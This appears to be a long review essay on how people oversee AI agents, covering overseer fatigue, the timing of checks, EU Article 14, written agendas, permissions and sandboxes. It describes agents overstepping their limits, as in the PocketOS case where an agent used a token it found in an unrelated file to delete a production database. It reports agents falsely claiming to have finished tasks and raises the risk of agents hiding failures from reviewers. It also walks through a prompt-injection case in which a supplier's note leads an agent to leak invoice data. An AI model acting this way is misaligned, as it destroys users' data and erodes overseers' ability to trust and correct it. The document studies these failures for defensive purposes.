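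### How overseeing an agent wears people down

Asking a person to decide helps only if she is in a fit state to decide well. Mitchell and colleagues support human oversight in their 2026 paper, but their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that present agents make oversight very hard to do, and that doing it makes people worse at it.

Part of the trouble is that the user must check that the agent is acting safely while trying to get her own work done. She would need to inspect material that includes the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose, the inputs it gave them and the results. All this appears faster than she can read it, and there may be no way to find out why the agent changed its plan. Each request for approval requires her to think like an expert on the task, foresee side effects and remember what has already happened.

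People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they lean towards its answer if they see it before forming their own (anchoring). Interfaces do little to counter either tendency. Mitchell and colleagues blame this on developers who measure an agent by its speed and the tasks it completes, and build displays around the agent's processing instead of what the overseer needs to understand.

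The longer-term worry predates AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary running because something unusual has gone wrong, but operators get less practice as the automation improves, so they are less prepared when it fails.

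Bainbridge describes several ways in which this happens:

- Manual skills decay without use. An experienced operator makes a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects repeatedly.
- Knowledge of how the plant behaves comes from running it. The first operators of an automated plant rely on what they learned under manual control, and their successors will never have learned it.
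- Operators need a current picture of the process in their heads. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour early to build one up.
- Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

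Bainbridge also identifies a problem that practice cannot fix. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, then checking its decisions as it makes them is "an impossible task" for the operator, who can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Not all of this applies to the secretary agent. The half-hour limit applies to watching for rare signals, whereas forty prompts an hour tire people through repetition. Prompting only for consequential actions avoids both problems, since the group leader doesn't have to watch a screen and gets few prompts. But it doesn't help her keep track of what the agent has been doing. When she has to decide whether to decline a journalist's request, she may not know what the agent told the same journalist on Tuesday.

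The evidence that AI agents have these effects is suggestive but still limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is a different task from supervising an agent. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people that linked frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking, but the survey cannot show which caused which.

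Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of an agent. Tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, so training favours confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make reviewers even less likely to look closely. An agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect might also learn to leave its failures where the overseer won't look. The paper presents the loop as a risk and does not show it happening in a deployed agent.

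### Keeping the overseer able to judge

The first remedy in the 2026 paper is deliberate friction. The user might record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, which prevents anchoring, or answer a question such as "what would change your mind?" before approving something important. For consequential actions, the interface could offer several options instead of the single proposal that most interfaces now show for approval or rejection.

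Other remedies help her regain a sense of what is going on. The agent can finish a sensible unit of work and present all the changes at once, so that she can judge related actions together. This would suit the group leader, who would notice sixteen refusals to students more easily on one page than in sixteen separate prompts. Software can also check whatever doesn't require judgement.

Employers can also enforce breaks, rotate people between supervised and unassisted work, and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested in 1983 that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if managers won't take that idea seriously. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that employers drop output targets that penalise careful review.

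An employer could check whether review still works by tracking whether people approve faster as tasks get harder, or by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. Both methods are workplace surveillance, and people may start aiming for a good score instead of a careful review. Bainbridge warns that artificially increasing a computer's failures would be a mistake, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planted errors can avoid this only if they are rare or if reviewers know about them, and either condition makes them less useful as a test.

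These measures suit a company with a team of reviewers much better than a professor with one agent, who has nobody to rotate with. The paper also recommends an overseer who does not benefit from approving the output, but someone who supervises her own agent always benefits, because approving gets her work done.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, to which they reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong or pull people towards the agent's answer, and do not help someone too tired to read them. The third is that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that training on human preferences depends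 on the judgement that oversight weakens. The second reply is the best supported. The first may fail for people who use agents daily for years, and nobody has studied them for long enough to know.

### When to ask

Suppose the group leader has the agent organise a workshop, which takes 20 steps, each with a 3% chance of going wrong. Assume the errors are independent and an uncorrected error spoils the result. The chance that every step goes right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so the chance of at least one error is about 46%.

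Now suppose she checks the work after step 10 and corrects any mistakes. The agent is as likely as before to make one, but only a mistake in the last ten steps can now spoil the workshop. The chance of that is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If she notices a problem only half the time, the chance of a spoiled workshop is about 36%.

Checking midway saves work even if the person would have caught every error at the end. Suppose the agent has to redo everything from the first error to the next check, and gets it right the second time. It would repeat about 5.2 steps on average with a single check at the end, and about 3.0 with another check in the middle.

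*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a rule for spacing checks. If each step is correct with probability *p*, and the chance of no errors between checks should be at least *τ*, then the agent can take at most ln *τ* / ln *p* steps between checks, rounded down. With a 90% target, an agent that gets 97% of steps right can take three steps between checks, and one that gets 99% right can take ten.

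Checks at intervals stop errors from accumulating, but they are not enough on their own, however they are spaced. If the agent sends out the invitations at step 7, a check at step 10 comes too late to stop them. Li and colleagues therefore also call for checks before serious irreversible actions.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, tested with human participants when an agent's work should be checked. Seven of the eight participants in a preliminary study disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, participants usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers built a model that compares the time a check takes with the time it is likely to save, and places checks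 to minimize the expected total time.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks during the task cut the average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. These checks shortened the task by about 29% when the agent's error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened the task by 4.5% when the error came late.

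Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the simulated agents' assumed success rates were only 87.5% to 93% per step. A more reliable agent would finish many runs without a mistake, and in those runs extra checks would only add time. The experiment also counted only time, so it supports checking early in long, error-prone tasks but provides little evidence about when to ask before an action that could hurt someone. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

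### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI, but it does not require a person to approve each consequential action. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as amended to July 2026, obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

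- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or something similar.

Only one provision resembles this view. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

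The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use. One category covers sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and another covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The group leader's secretary agent would probably fall outside both, unless she also used it for a task like deciding which applicants to admit. An amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products.

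Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules like these list what overseers must do but barely address whether anyone could do it at every decision. The provision on over-reliance illustrates the problem, because people can know about automation bias and still give in to it. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a sign-off is meaningful only if the signer has the evidence, time and power to refuse. Otherwise the overseer may become the moral crumple zone described earlier. Valente thinks Article 14 suits systems that advise a person before she acts, and wants the law to specify actions that agents may never take alone.

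### Who picks the consequential actions

The main objection to this view is that someone has to decide which actions are sent to the person, and it is usually the agent or its maker. A person who gets ten approval requests a day does not see the hundreds of other actions that someone else classed as unimportant. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which software blocks some actions, allows others and sends the rest to a person. According to the paper, this arrangement depends entirely on how accurately the software sorts the actions.

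Sorting actions by how consequential they are is difficult even for specialists. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents use, with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed a sample. Of the 148 ratings from that review, 75 matched the original class, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Sufi made 139 of these ratings by approving an AI's proposals in batches. Waghmare and Sufi report this and do not treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy. The batch approvals show how easily a person can end up approving in bulk the list of actions that a person must decide.

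An action can also look harmless by itself but complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

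Defenders of the view can reply that the agent need not do the sorting. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing the points where a person must decide into a specification that separate software enforces, so that the agent cannot skip them. The classifier that Waghmare and Sufi built puts any tool it does not recognise in the highest class, so gaps in the list produce extra prompts. They also tested a rule that, once the agent has read any data in a session, requires it to ask before sending anything to an unapproved destination. On recordings of earlier agent runs, this rule would have caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks where the researchers could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule added only nine prompts to 1,895. But all eleven extra catches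 depended on treating opening a web page as a possible leak, and the recordings came from a single older model.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval prompt that shows the user's original restriction next to the combined effect of the agent's steps. In their 80-person study, people approved 24% of unsafe requests with this prompt, compared with 55% with an ordinary one.

Under this reply, the agent no longer does the sorting, but most of the work moves to before the run begins, when the group leader, or someone she trusts, has to write down which kinds of action count as consequential. Yet the case for this view started from the fact that nobody can list everything an agent may do. Having the agent ask about every unfamiliar action covers some of the gap but means more prompts. It would not have caught the sixteen refusals to students, since declining a meeting is one of the most familiar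 things a secretary does. A rule requiring the agent to ask after its third refusal to students in a week would have caught them, but only if the group leader had thought of it before the week began.

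## The view that control can be exercised before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues propose that the group leader exercise most of her control before the agent starts work, which they call anticipatory oversight. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may do and what matters to her, and revises the document after reading what the agent did. Their account rests on the idea that a principal who cannot foresee every case can still correct her instructions once she has seen what they led to. It answers the dilemma that reviewing each action uses up the time that delegating was supposed to save, while reviewing totals afterwards comes too late.

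According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complex chains of actions, and should instead make decisions at set points that depend on how risky and reversible an action is. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, compares steering an agent beforehand, watching it live and auditing it afterwards, and finds each necessary but limited. Baum and colleagues also want oversight before an agent acts to complement oversight during and after.

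A car's emergency brake shows how control in advance can work. It acts too fast for the driver to correct it, but she may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux, who use this example, say that a reviewer asks whether a decision was acceptable, while someone who sets conditions asks whether they adequately limit the decisions open to the system. The person who sets them cannot change any single decision this way. Whether to call this "oversight" is partly a choice of words. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control, which they define as something people exercise beforehand or in real time, so they would presumably call it control.

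### What the agenda contains

Baum and colleagues call the principal's document a normative agenda. It states the conditions under which she keeps the delegation going, and it has four kinds of content:

- Purposes are what the agent should pursue, and which purpose wins when two conflict.
- Authorisation boundaries separate the actions, tools, data and people that are within its remit from those that are not.
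- Considerations are the values and commitments it should weigh when no rule settles a case. These are the principal's distal reasons, the broad ones behind many actions.
- Escalation conditions are the circumstances in which it must stop and ask a person.

A first agenda for the secretary agent might read:

> Purpose: Answer routine mail and arrange meetings, so I have time for research and supervision. Work for a grant deadline comes before meetings.
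>
> Authorisation boundary: You may accept, move and decline meetings. You may not send an unpublished manuscript to anyone outside the group.
>
> Consideration: I owe my students time. Short notice is a good reason to turn most people down, but students often cannot ask earlier.
>
> Escalation condition: Ask me before you answer a complaint, and whenever two of these entries conflict and nothing here settles which matters more.

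The last entry lets the group leader make some decisions during the run, but she has chosen in advance which ones. An escalation condition can depend on the agent's uncertainty, the novelty of a case, the stakes, or a drift across many actions.

The group leader does not have to invent all of this, because much of it follows from her roles. But roles conflict. A student may need urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, and the group leader may privately hold a stricter view of confidentiality than her university. In such cases she has to choose what to write, and may not realise she had a choice until she sees what the agent did.

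The agenda commits her as well as the agent, because other people can hold her to it. But it has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues name three kinds of mechanism: training that disposes the model to respond to such reasons, limits built into the agent's own software, and external limits, such as a monitor that halts the run. A filter on attachments could enforce much of the boundary about manuscripts, but the consideration about students depends almost entirely on how the model interprets it.

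The closest widely used equivalent of an agenda is the file of standing instructions that programmers keep for coding agents. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, collected 7,310 rules from 83 software projects and surveyed 99 developers. The developers rated rules about a system's overall architecture most important, at 4.25 out of 5, but these made up under 3% of the rules in the projects. Rules about coding practice and workflow were far more common. About 78% of the developers said they changed rules to correct the AI's mistakes, and they typically did so by adding a prohibition. If principals write agendas in the same way, their agendas will contain many boundaries and few considerations.

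### Why it holds reasons and not only rules

Suppose the group leader's practice is to decline unsolicited press requests, and one comes from a long-standing collaborator who is writing a newspaper article. The permission to decline no longer holds, although nothing was wrong with the original practice. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that a good conclusion can fail when a new fact is added. In ordinary deductive logic, by contrast, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

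Baum and colleagues say that no fuller statement of the press default could have prevented this. That is too strong for this one exception, which she could have written down in ten words, but it is more convincing for exceptions in general. The next journalist may be correcting an error about the group's work, and the one after that may be a former student. The same fact can even be a reason for opposite actions. A request for a manuscript is a reason to send it if a co-author is asking, but a reason for caution if the person asking runs a competing laboratory.

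They therefore want the agenda to record defaults, the reasons for them and any known exceptions, with room for more. They do not say that every case is unique. An agent needs some general guidance before it starts, and role-based defaults supply much of it.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, a paper on which Baum is also an author, show how software could hold such reasons. One module works out which types of action are permissible, a second chooses the most useful action among them, and a third blocks any choice that falls outside. The first module stores defaults and a ranking between them. The paper's example is an AI therapist that starts with two:

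1. If information is private, protect it.
2. If the patient expresses a wish, follow it. This outranks the first default.

A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The first default applies to his location, so the system keeps it private and does nothing. A human adviser then tells the system that it should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The system adds a third default, "if harm is foreseeable, report it", and ranks it above the first, which still protects privacy in every other case.

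Next, the patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. The second and third defaults now conflict, and nobody has ranked them. The design leaves the choice to the module that searches for the most useful action. According to Baum and colleagues, this case needs an escalation condition, because a person should resolve an unranked conflict when a life is at stake.

Recorded reasons also help whoever revises the instructions. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed nearly 250,000 instructions for coding agents across 1,867 software projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life, and only 0.9% of instructions came with a reason. Chakrabarti argues that people are afraid to delete an instruction once they have forgotten why it is there. Removing instructions one at a time does not show which are needed,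 because if two serve the same need, each will seem unnecessary while the other remains. The median file had 39 instructions, so a complete check would mean testing about 550 billion (2³⁹) combinations. Someone who knows the reason for an instruction can check whether that reason still applies.

Chakrabarti tested this on small artificial tasks in which AI systems maintained the instructions and the smallest adequate set of instructions was roughly known. After 51 rounds, files without reasons were about three times the size of that set, while files with reasons were only 1.4% larger. Both kinds satisfied the same share of the hidden requirements. The model that carried out the tasks never saw the reasons, so the experiment shows that reasons make revision easier, but not whether an agent behaves better when it can read them.

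Cai and colleagues give some grounds to doubt this. They measured how well software projects complied with 160 rules before and after someone added or changed each rule. Compliance rose from 33% to 98% for rules about managing dependencies, which are quite specific, but only from 34% to 40% for rules about documentation. They conclude that broad rules control language models poorly, and advise developers to write specific rules with clear triggers. A documentation rule is not much like a commitment to one's students, and some of these categories contained only a handful of rules. Even so, a principal would be sensible to pair each broad consideration with a specific instruction.

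### One cycle

Baum and colleagues describe anticipatory oversight as a spiral of specification, action and inspection, in which each inspection leads to a revised agenda.

Before Monday, the group leader tries the agenda above on a copy of last month's mail. The agent mistakes automatic notices from the library for complaints and stops to ask about each one, so she limits the condition to complaints from people. Then she lets it run. A report to a funder is due on Thursday, so the agent declines all meetings on Wednesday and Thursday, including one with a student who has to submit her thesis on Friday. It does not ask the group leader first, because the agenda puts grant deadlines before meetings, which seems to settle the matter.

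On Friday the group leader reads the week's refusals, grouped by correspondent. Baum and colleagues expect her to learn three sorts of thing from this:

- She finds commitments that she held without having written them down. She would never have put the report before this student, because she could have finished it on Wednesday night.
- She finds choices that the agenda left open. Two students wanted the same hour and the agent gave it to the one who wrote first. She is not sure what she would have done.
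- She hears objections from people whom the agent's actions affected. The student says that ten minutes on the phone would have been enough.

She then rewrites the first entry: "Work for a grant deadline comes before meetings, because a late report can cost us our funding. The exception is a meeting with a student who has her own deadline that week." She also lets the agent offer a short call instead of refusing. She marks the question of the two students as undecided and tells the agent to ask if it comes up again. The agent starts using the new version on Monday. Every few months, she may look for patterns that take longer to appear, perhaps with her students, and she may rethink the whole agenda when she changes jobs or takes on a new funder.

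People seem to find out what they want by looking at results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people supervise a web-browsing agent and found that the participants' idea of a correct answer often changed as they worked with the agent.

The student in the example still lost her meeting, because inspection happens after the agent acts. The second half of the dilemma therefore applies to inspection too. The group leader is better off than someone who glances at monthly totals, because she has a written standard to compare the week with and her correction covers every later case. Inspection suits harms that build up from many small actions, but the group leader can prevent a single disastrous action only if a boundary or escalation condition written beforehand covers it.

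### What the system must make possible

A careful principal can do all this only with suitable software. Baum and colleagues say the software must meet three requirements, which they call articulability, inspectability and modifiability.

Articulability means that the professor can express the agenda in a form that keeps its reasons, exceptions and open questions. Software that reduces the agenda to a closed list fails this requirement even if it decides every case correctly. She can easily write such an agenda in plain English, but the agent must also recognise when a reason applies. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which language models did well on tidy moral vignettes but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from vignettes that, like a professor's inbox, contained a lot of irrelevant detail.

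Inspectability means that a person can check the agent's trajectory against the agenda. The software has to record enough of the reasons for each action and group actions so that drift from the agenda is visible. The record also has to be short enough for a person, not just a machine, to read.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), coding agents acted on an outdated instruction in 133 runs but mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only two. Someone reading the log would see the wrong command without learning that her own instruction had caused it.

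Better displays have limited benefits. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which is fairly close to reading a trajectory against an agenda. Their twelve participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate at judging the agent's answers, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Earlier participants had often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's procedure looked reasonable. The studies were small and used single questions with a right answer. They did not test whether a person would notice sixteen refusals to students in a table, which is probably easier than finding one bad step in a long log.

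Modifiability means that she can change one consideration without having the model retrained, and that the change reliably takes effect before the next inspection. A text file is easy to edit. Cai and colleagues tracked 160 rules and found that average compliance rose from 49% to 72% after a rule was added or changed, then slipped to about 65% within four or five further project updates. Developers may have caused part of the rise themselves, since they tend to edit the relevant code at the same time as the rule.

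The opposite problem is an entry that nobody revises. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that an instruction often records how things stood when someone wrote it, but is phrased as a command. When circumstances change, the record becomes false and the command stays as forceful as before. An agent whose agenda tells it to send exam questions to Dr Weber will keep sending them after Dr Weber has left.

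### Four failures, and who could have prevented them

When an agent does harm under an agenda, Baum and colleagues ask at which point the process broke down.

| Failure | How it might happen with the secretary agent | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The group leader never wrote that students take priority | The principal |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the software condensed her agenda and lost the exception | The provider of the agent |
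| Compliance | The exception reached the model, which turned the student away regardless | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody read the week's refusals, or the log did not show whom the agent refused | The principal if she skipped the reading, the provider if the log was inadequate |

Harm can also occur when none of these has gone wrong. The principal is then not at fault but still owes an explanation, which is the strict answerability described earlier.

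Telling the failures apart requires a record of what the agent understood the agenda to permit, which the design by Jahn and colleagues keeps. After a bad action, the first module can check whether it had wrongly permitted that type of action, or whether the second module chose a forbidden action and the third failed to block it. In most current agents, a single language model both interprets the instructions and acts on them.

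The line between specification and translation is also less clear than it appears in the table. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents the same page of rules. One rule was to do exactly what the task asked, and another was to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, which the tasks had not asked for. Dhuri had not noticed the clash and so had not ranked the rules. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, added the safeguard and passed 68% of Dhuri's hidden tests, compared with 99% without the page. Dhuri could have prevented this by ranking the rules, which makes it a specification failure. But the other three agents interpreted the page as Dhuri intended, so using a different model would also have prevented it.

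European law divides the work similarly. Article 14 of the AI Act places the design duty on providers, and the Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them. Baum and colleagues think writing the agenda could fall under this second duty. They also note that a user who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on a provider's obligations, and that nobody yet knows whether writing a detailed agenda could count as such a modification.

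### Ritual, time and other people's agents

The documents that anticipatory oversight produces can give a false impression of control. An organisation could write an agenda, hold an inspection every Friday and file the minutes while the agent carries on as before. Baum and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). In that study, people with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds each. They had been told that university rules required a human overseer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was mainly about designing better interfaces, so it supports the objection only indirectly, but it shows how an institution can have an overseer whose checking achieves little.

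Baum and colleagues reply that their account makes a ritual easier to recognise. A real agenda contains reasons, while a document written for compliance tends to be a flat checklist. A real inspection looks for patterns across the trajectory. The principal also remains answerable even if her records are in order. They concede that none of this prevents the ritual. The tracking test described earlier is a more direct way to detect it. If the agent treats the same mail identically whichever agenda entry the principal changes, the agenda is not controlling the agent's behaviour.

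Lack of time may be the more serious difficulty. At forty items an hour, the secretary agent handles 1,600 in a forty-hour week, and reading them at ten seconds each would take the group leader almost four and a half hours. In practice, people check only a sample. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb. Baum and colleagues accept that an unsupported principal will fail even if the software is sound. They want tools that reduce the load and institutions that treat the remaining hours of review as a fixed part of the job. A university might agree to that, but someone who uses an agent for her private mail has no such institution.

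An agenda also cannot replace the power to interrupt the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that oversight only before the work starts, such as an initial consent screen, is not enough, and that a person must be able to withdraw permission partway through a task. Baum and colleagues provide for this with their escalation conditions and external limits. But an escalation condition works only for problems that somebody anticipated, so the group leader needs a way to stop the agent for reasons not in the agenda.

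Finally, the account covers one person who supervises one or more agents. Baum and colleagues leave out agents that negotiate with each other, several principals who share an agent, and principals that are organisations. They think the cycle could be extended to several principals, and that the difficulty is working out who is responsible for what. The account therefore excludes the many agents that companies deploy. The group leader's collaborators may also soon have secretary agents of their own, and if two agents settle on a meeting time that suits neither principal, each may have followed its agenda perfectly. Even a single principal does not decide her agenda alone, since her employer and her funder restrict what she can put in it.

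Baum and colleagues do not think that present systems meet their three demands in any substantial sense, partly because of reports that agents disclosed sensitive information or claimed to have finished tasks that they had not. They conclude that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent requires an agenda, and the software cannot support one, people should wait before deploying the agent. In their view, the duty to guard against harm includes deciding whether to use the agent at all. They say that whether deploying it anyway would break the AI Act depends on the case, because the Act ties oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context.

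The group leader could delegate to her agent in stages, starting with room bookings and newsletters, where a few boundaries cover nearly everything she cares about. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements only as an agent shows that it is reliable. Following this advice, she would handle her students' requests herself until she had changed the entry about them and seen the agent's answers change with it.

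## The view that limits and automated checks should carry most of the control

The owner of a company gives each department a budget, lets only a few people sign contracts, and pays auditors to look for trouble. She does not approve every purchase or write down what each employee should care about. A third view is that people should control agents in the same way. The principal limits what the agent can do, separate software checks what it does within those limits, and she keeps a few important decisions for herself.

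The main argument for this view is that limits work even when the agent misunderstands its instructions and nobody is watching. A secretary agent told "Never send out unpublished manuscripts" might misinterpret or ignore the instruction, but it cannot send manuscripts from a folder it cannot open. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that plain-language instructions are too ambiguous to be the only safeguard, and that limits on access to files, accounts and services still constrain a model that somebody has tricked.

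Limits also scale better than supervision. Once set, a spending cap needs no more of a person's attention for twenty agents than for one. Organisation theorists call the number of subordinates a manager can supervise well her "span of control". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, says it is crucial to find out how many agents a person can oversee before she tires or misses too much.

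### The main kinds of limit

An agent usually gets a permission as a token, a string of characters that it presents to an online service to get access. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and accounts, from limits on tasks. Resources can be listed, so ordinary software can enforce limits on them exactly. Tasks are harder to specify. A token can give access to the teaching calendar, but it can't make that access depend on whether the agent treats students fairly. South and colleagues suggest that the principal describe her limits in plain language, have a language model turn them into formal rules, and correct the rules before they take effect. If the group leader allows "the workshop folders, but nothing financial", she may find that the model's rules allow access to a folder with the speakers' bank details.

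Tomašev and colleagues would also make an agent's access to sensitive systems expire when its task ends, but let it keep standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse.

How narrow an agent's permissions can be depends on how it plans to do the task. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an agent that has to write a report from a set of records. It could process them locally or send a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. If it chooses the outside service, it needs permission to send the data out, even though the task could be done without it. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for a good enough plan *π* whose required permissions, *A(π)*, are all in the set already granted, *G* (that is, *A(π)* ⊆ *G*), and ask for more only if it finds none.

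A restriction can also fail to reach the service that has to enforce it. In another of their examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a token that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the token as valid and would deliver anything to anyone.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that keeps an agent away from other files, accounts and networks. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison says he wants coding agents to run in one by default. He trusts sandboxes more than checks that rely on AI, because a sandbox applies the same rule every time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. They suit programming better than correspondence,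 because a secretary agent needs access to the outside world to answer mail.

Spending caps work best when the agent does not enforce them itself. South and colleagues advise against giving an agent a card number and telling it to keep to a budget. A booking service can instead store the card and refuse payments above a limit. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a "mandate" that authorises the agent to spend, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that this limits what a failed task can cost.

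In staging, the agent prepares a change that takes effect only when somebody releases it. Another method is to let the change happen but keep the old version for a while. Tomašev and colleagues would have a system that fails at a step try again automatically if the step can be undone, but stop or call a person if the step is irreversible and important.

Logs don't prevent anything by themselves, but without them nobody can work out what to undo or who is responsible. South and colleagues suggest that a token could include an address where each service reports what the agent did, so that the principal does not have to rely on the agent's own account.

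The last limit is a working stop, and it takes more than a button. According to Zhou and Zhang, what withdrawing a permission achieves depends on how far the action has got:

- If the agent has not yet read a file, it no longer can.
- If it has already copied the file, only separate limits on the copy will help.
- If it has submitted a request, the service that received the request has to cancel it.
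- If a message has reached its recipient, nothing will recall it.

A purchase that times out may or may not have gone through. Withdrawing the agent's permission stops it from trying again but doesn't show whether the first attempt succeeded. Zhou and Zhang would count the item as possibly bought until the seller confirms.

### How one token defeated the other safeguards

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, recounts the incident from an interview with the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. To do this,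 it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Nine seconds later, PocketOS's customers had lost their reservations.

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, writes that the token was meant for routine changes to web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the steps for creating a token did not make clear which kind to pick.

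PocketOS had other safeguards, and the token made nearly all of them useless:

- **Separate workspace.** The agent was working in staging, but the token also worked on the live system.
- **Undo.** Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours. The token also opened an older programming interface, which deleted them at once.
- **Backups.** The same command made the backups look unavailable. Crane thought the newest copy he could restore was three months old.
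- **Instructions.** PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, and they did not prevent the deletion.
- **Stopping.** Crane was watching, but nine seconds gave him no time to understand what was happening.

Railway later recovered all the data. It also changed the older interface so that it too delays deletions by 48 hours, and now delays deleting backups. For agents, it recommends a connection with short-lived tokens that give access only to the projects a user selects.

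Crane blames the vendors, and Abdelwahab is partly advertising Railway's products, but their accounts agree on the facts that matter here. A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion even with every other weakness in place. A 48-hour delay on every route would have made the over-broad token much less dangerous. PocketOS had neither, and most of its other protections worked only if the agent used the route they were designed for.

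### An automated check within the limits

Permissions allow or block whole categories of action, so an agent that is allowed to edit any file in a project can usually ruin every file in it. Narrowing the permission further might stop the agent from doing its job. An automated check addresses this by judging each action against what the user asked for.

Anthropic's check for Claude Code, which it calls auto mode, lets routine actions through and blocks risky ones, after which the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. Fixed prohibitions come first, and Anthropic applies these in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. The check itself then follows rules written in ordinary prose. In Anthropic's documentation they have an order of precedence:

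1. Some actions are never approved, whatever the user says. The built-in example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination.
2. Other destructive actions are blocked unless something below permits them.
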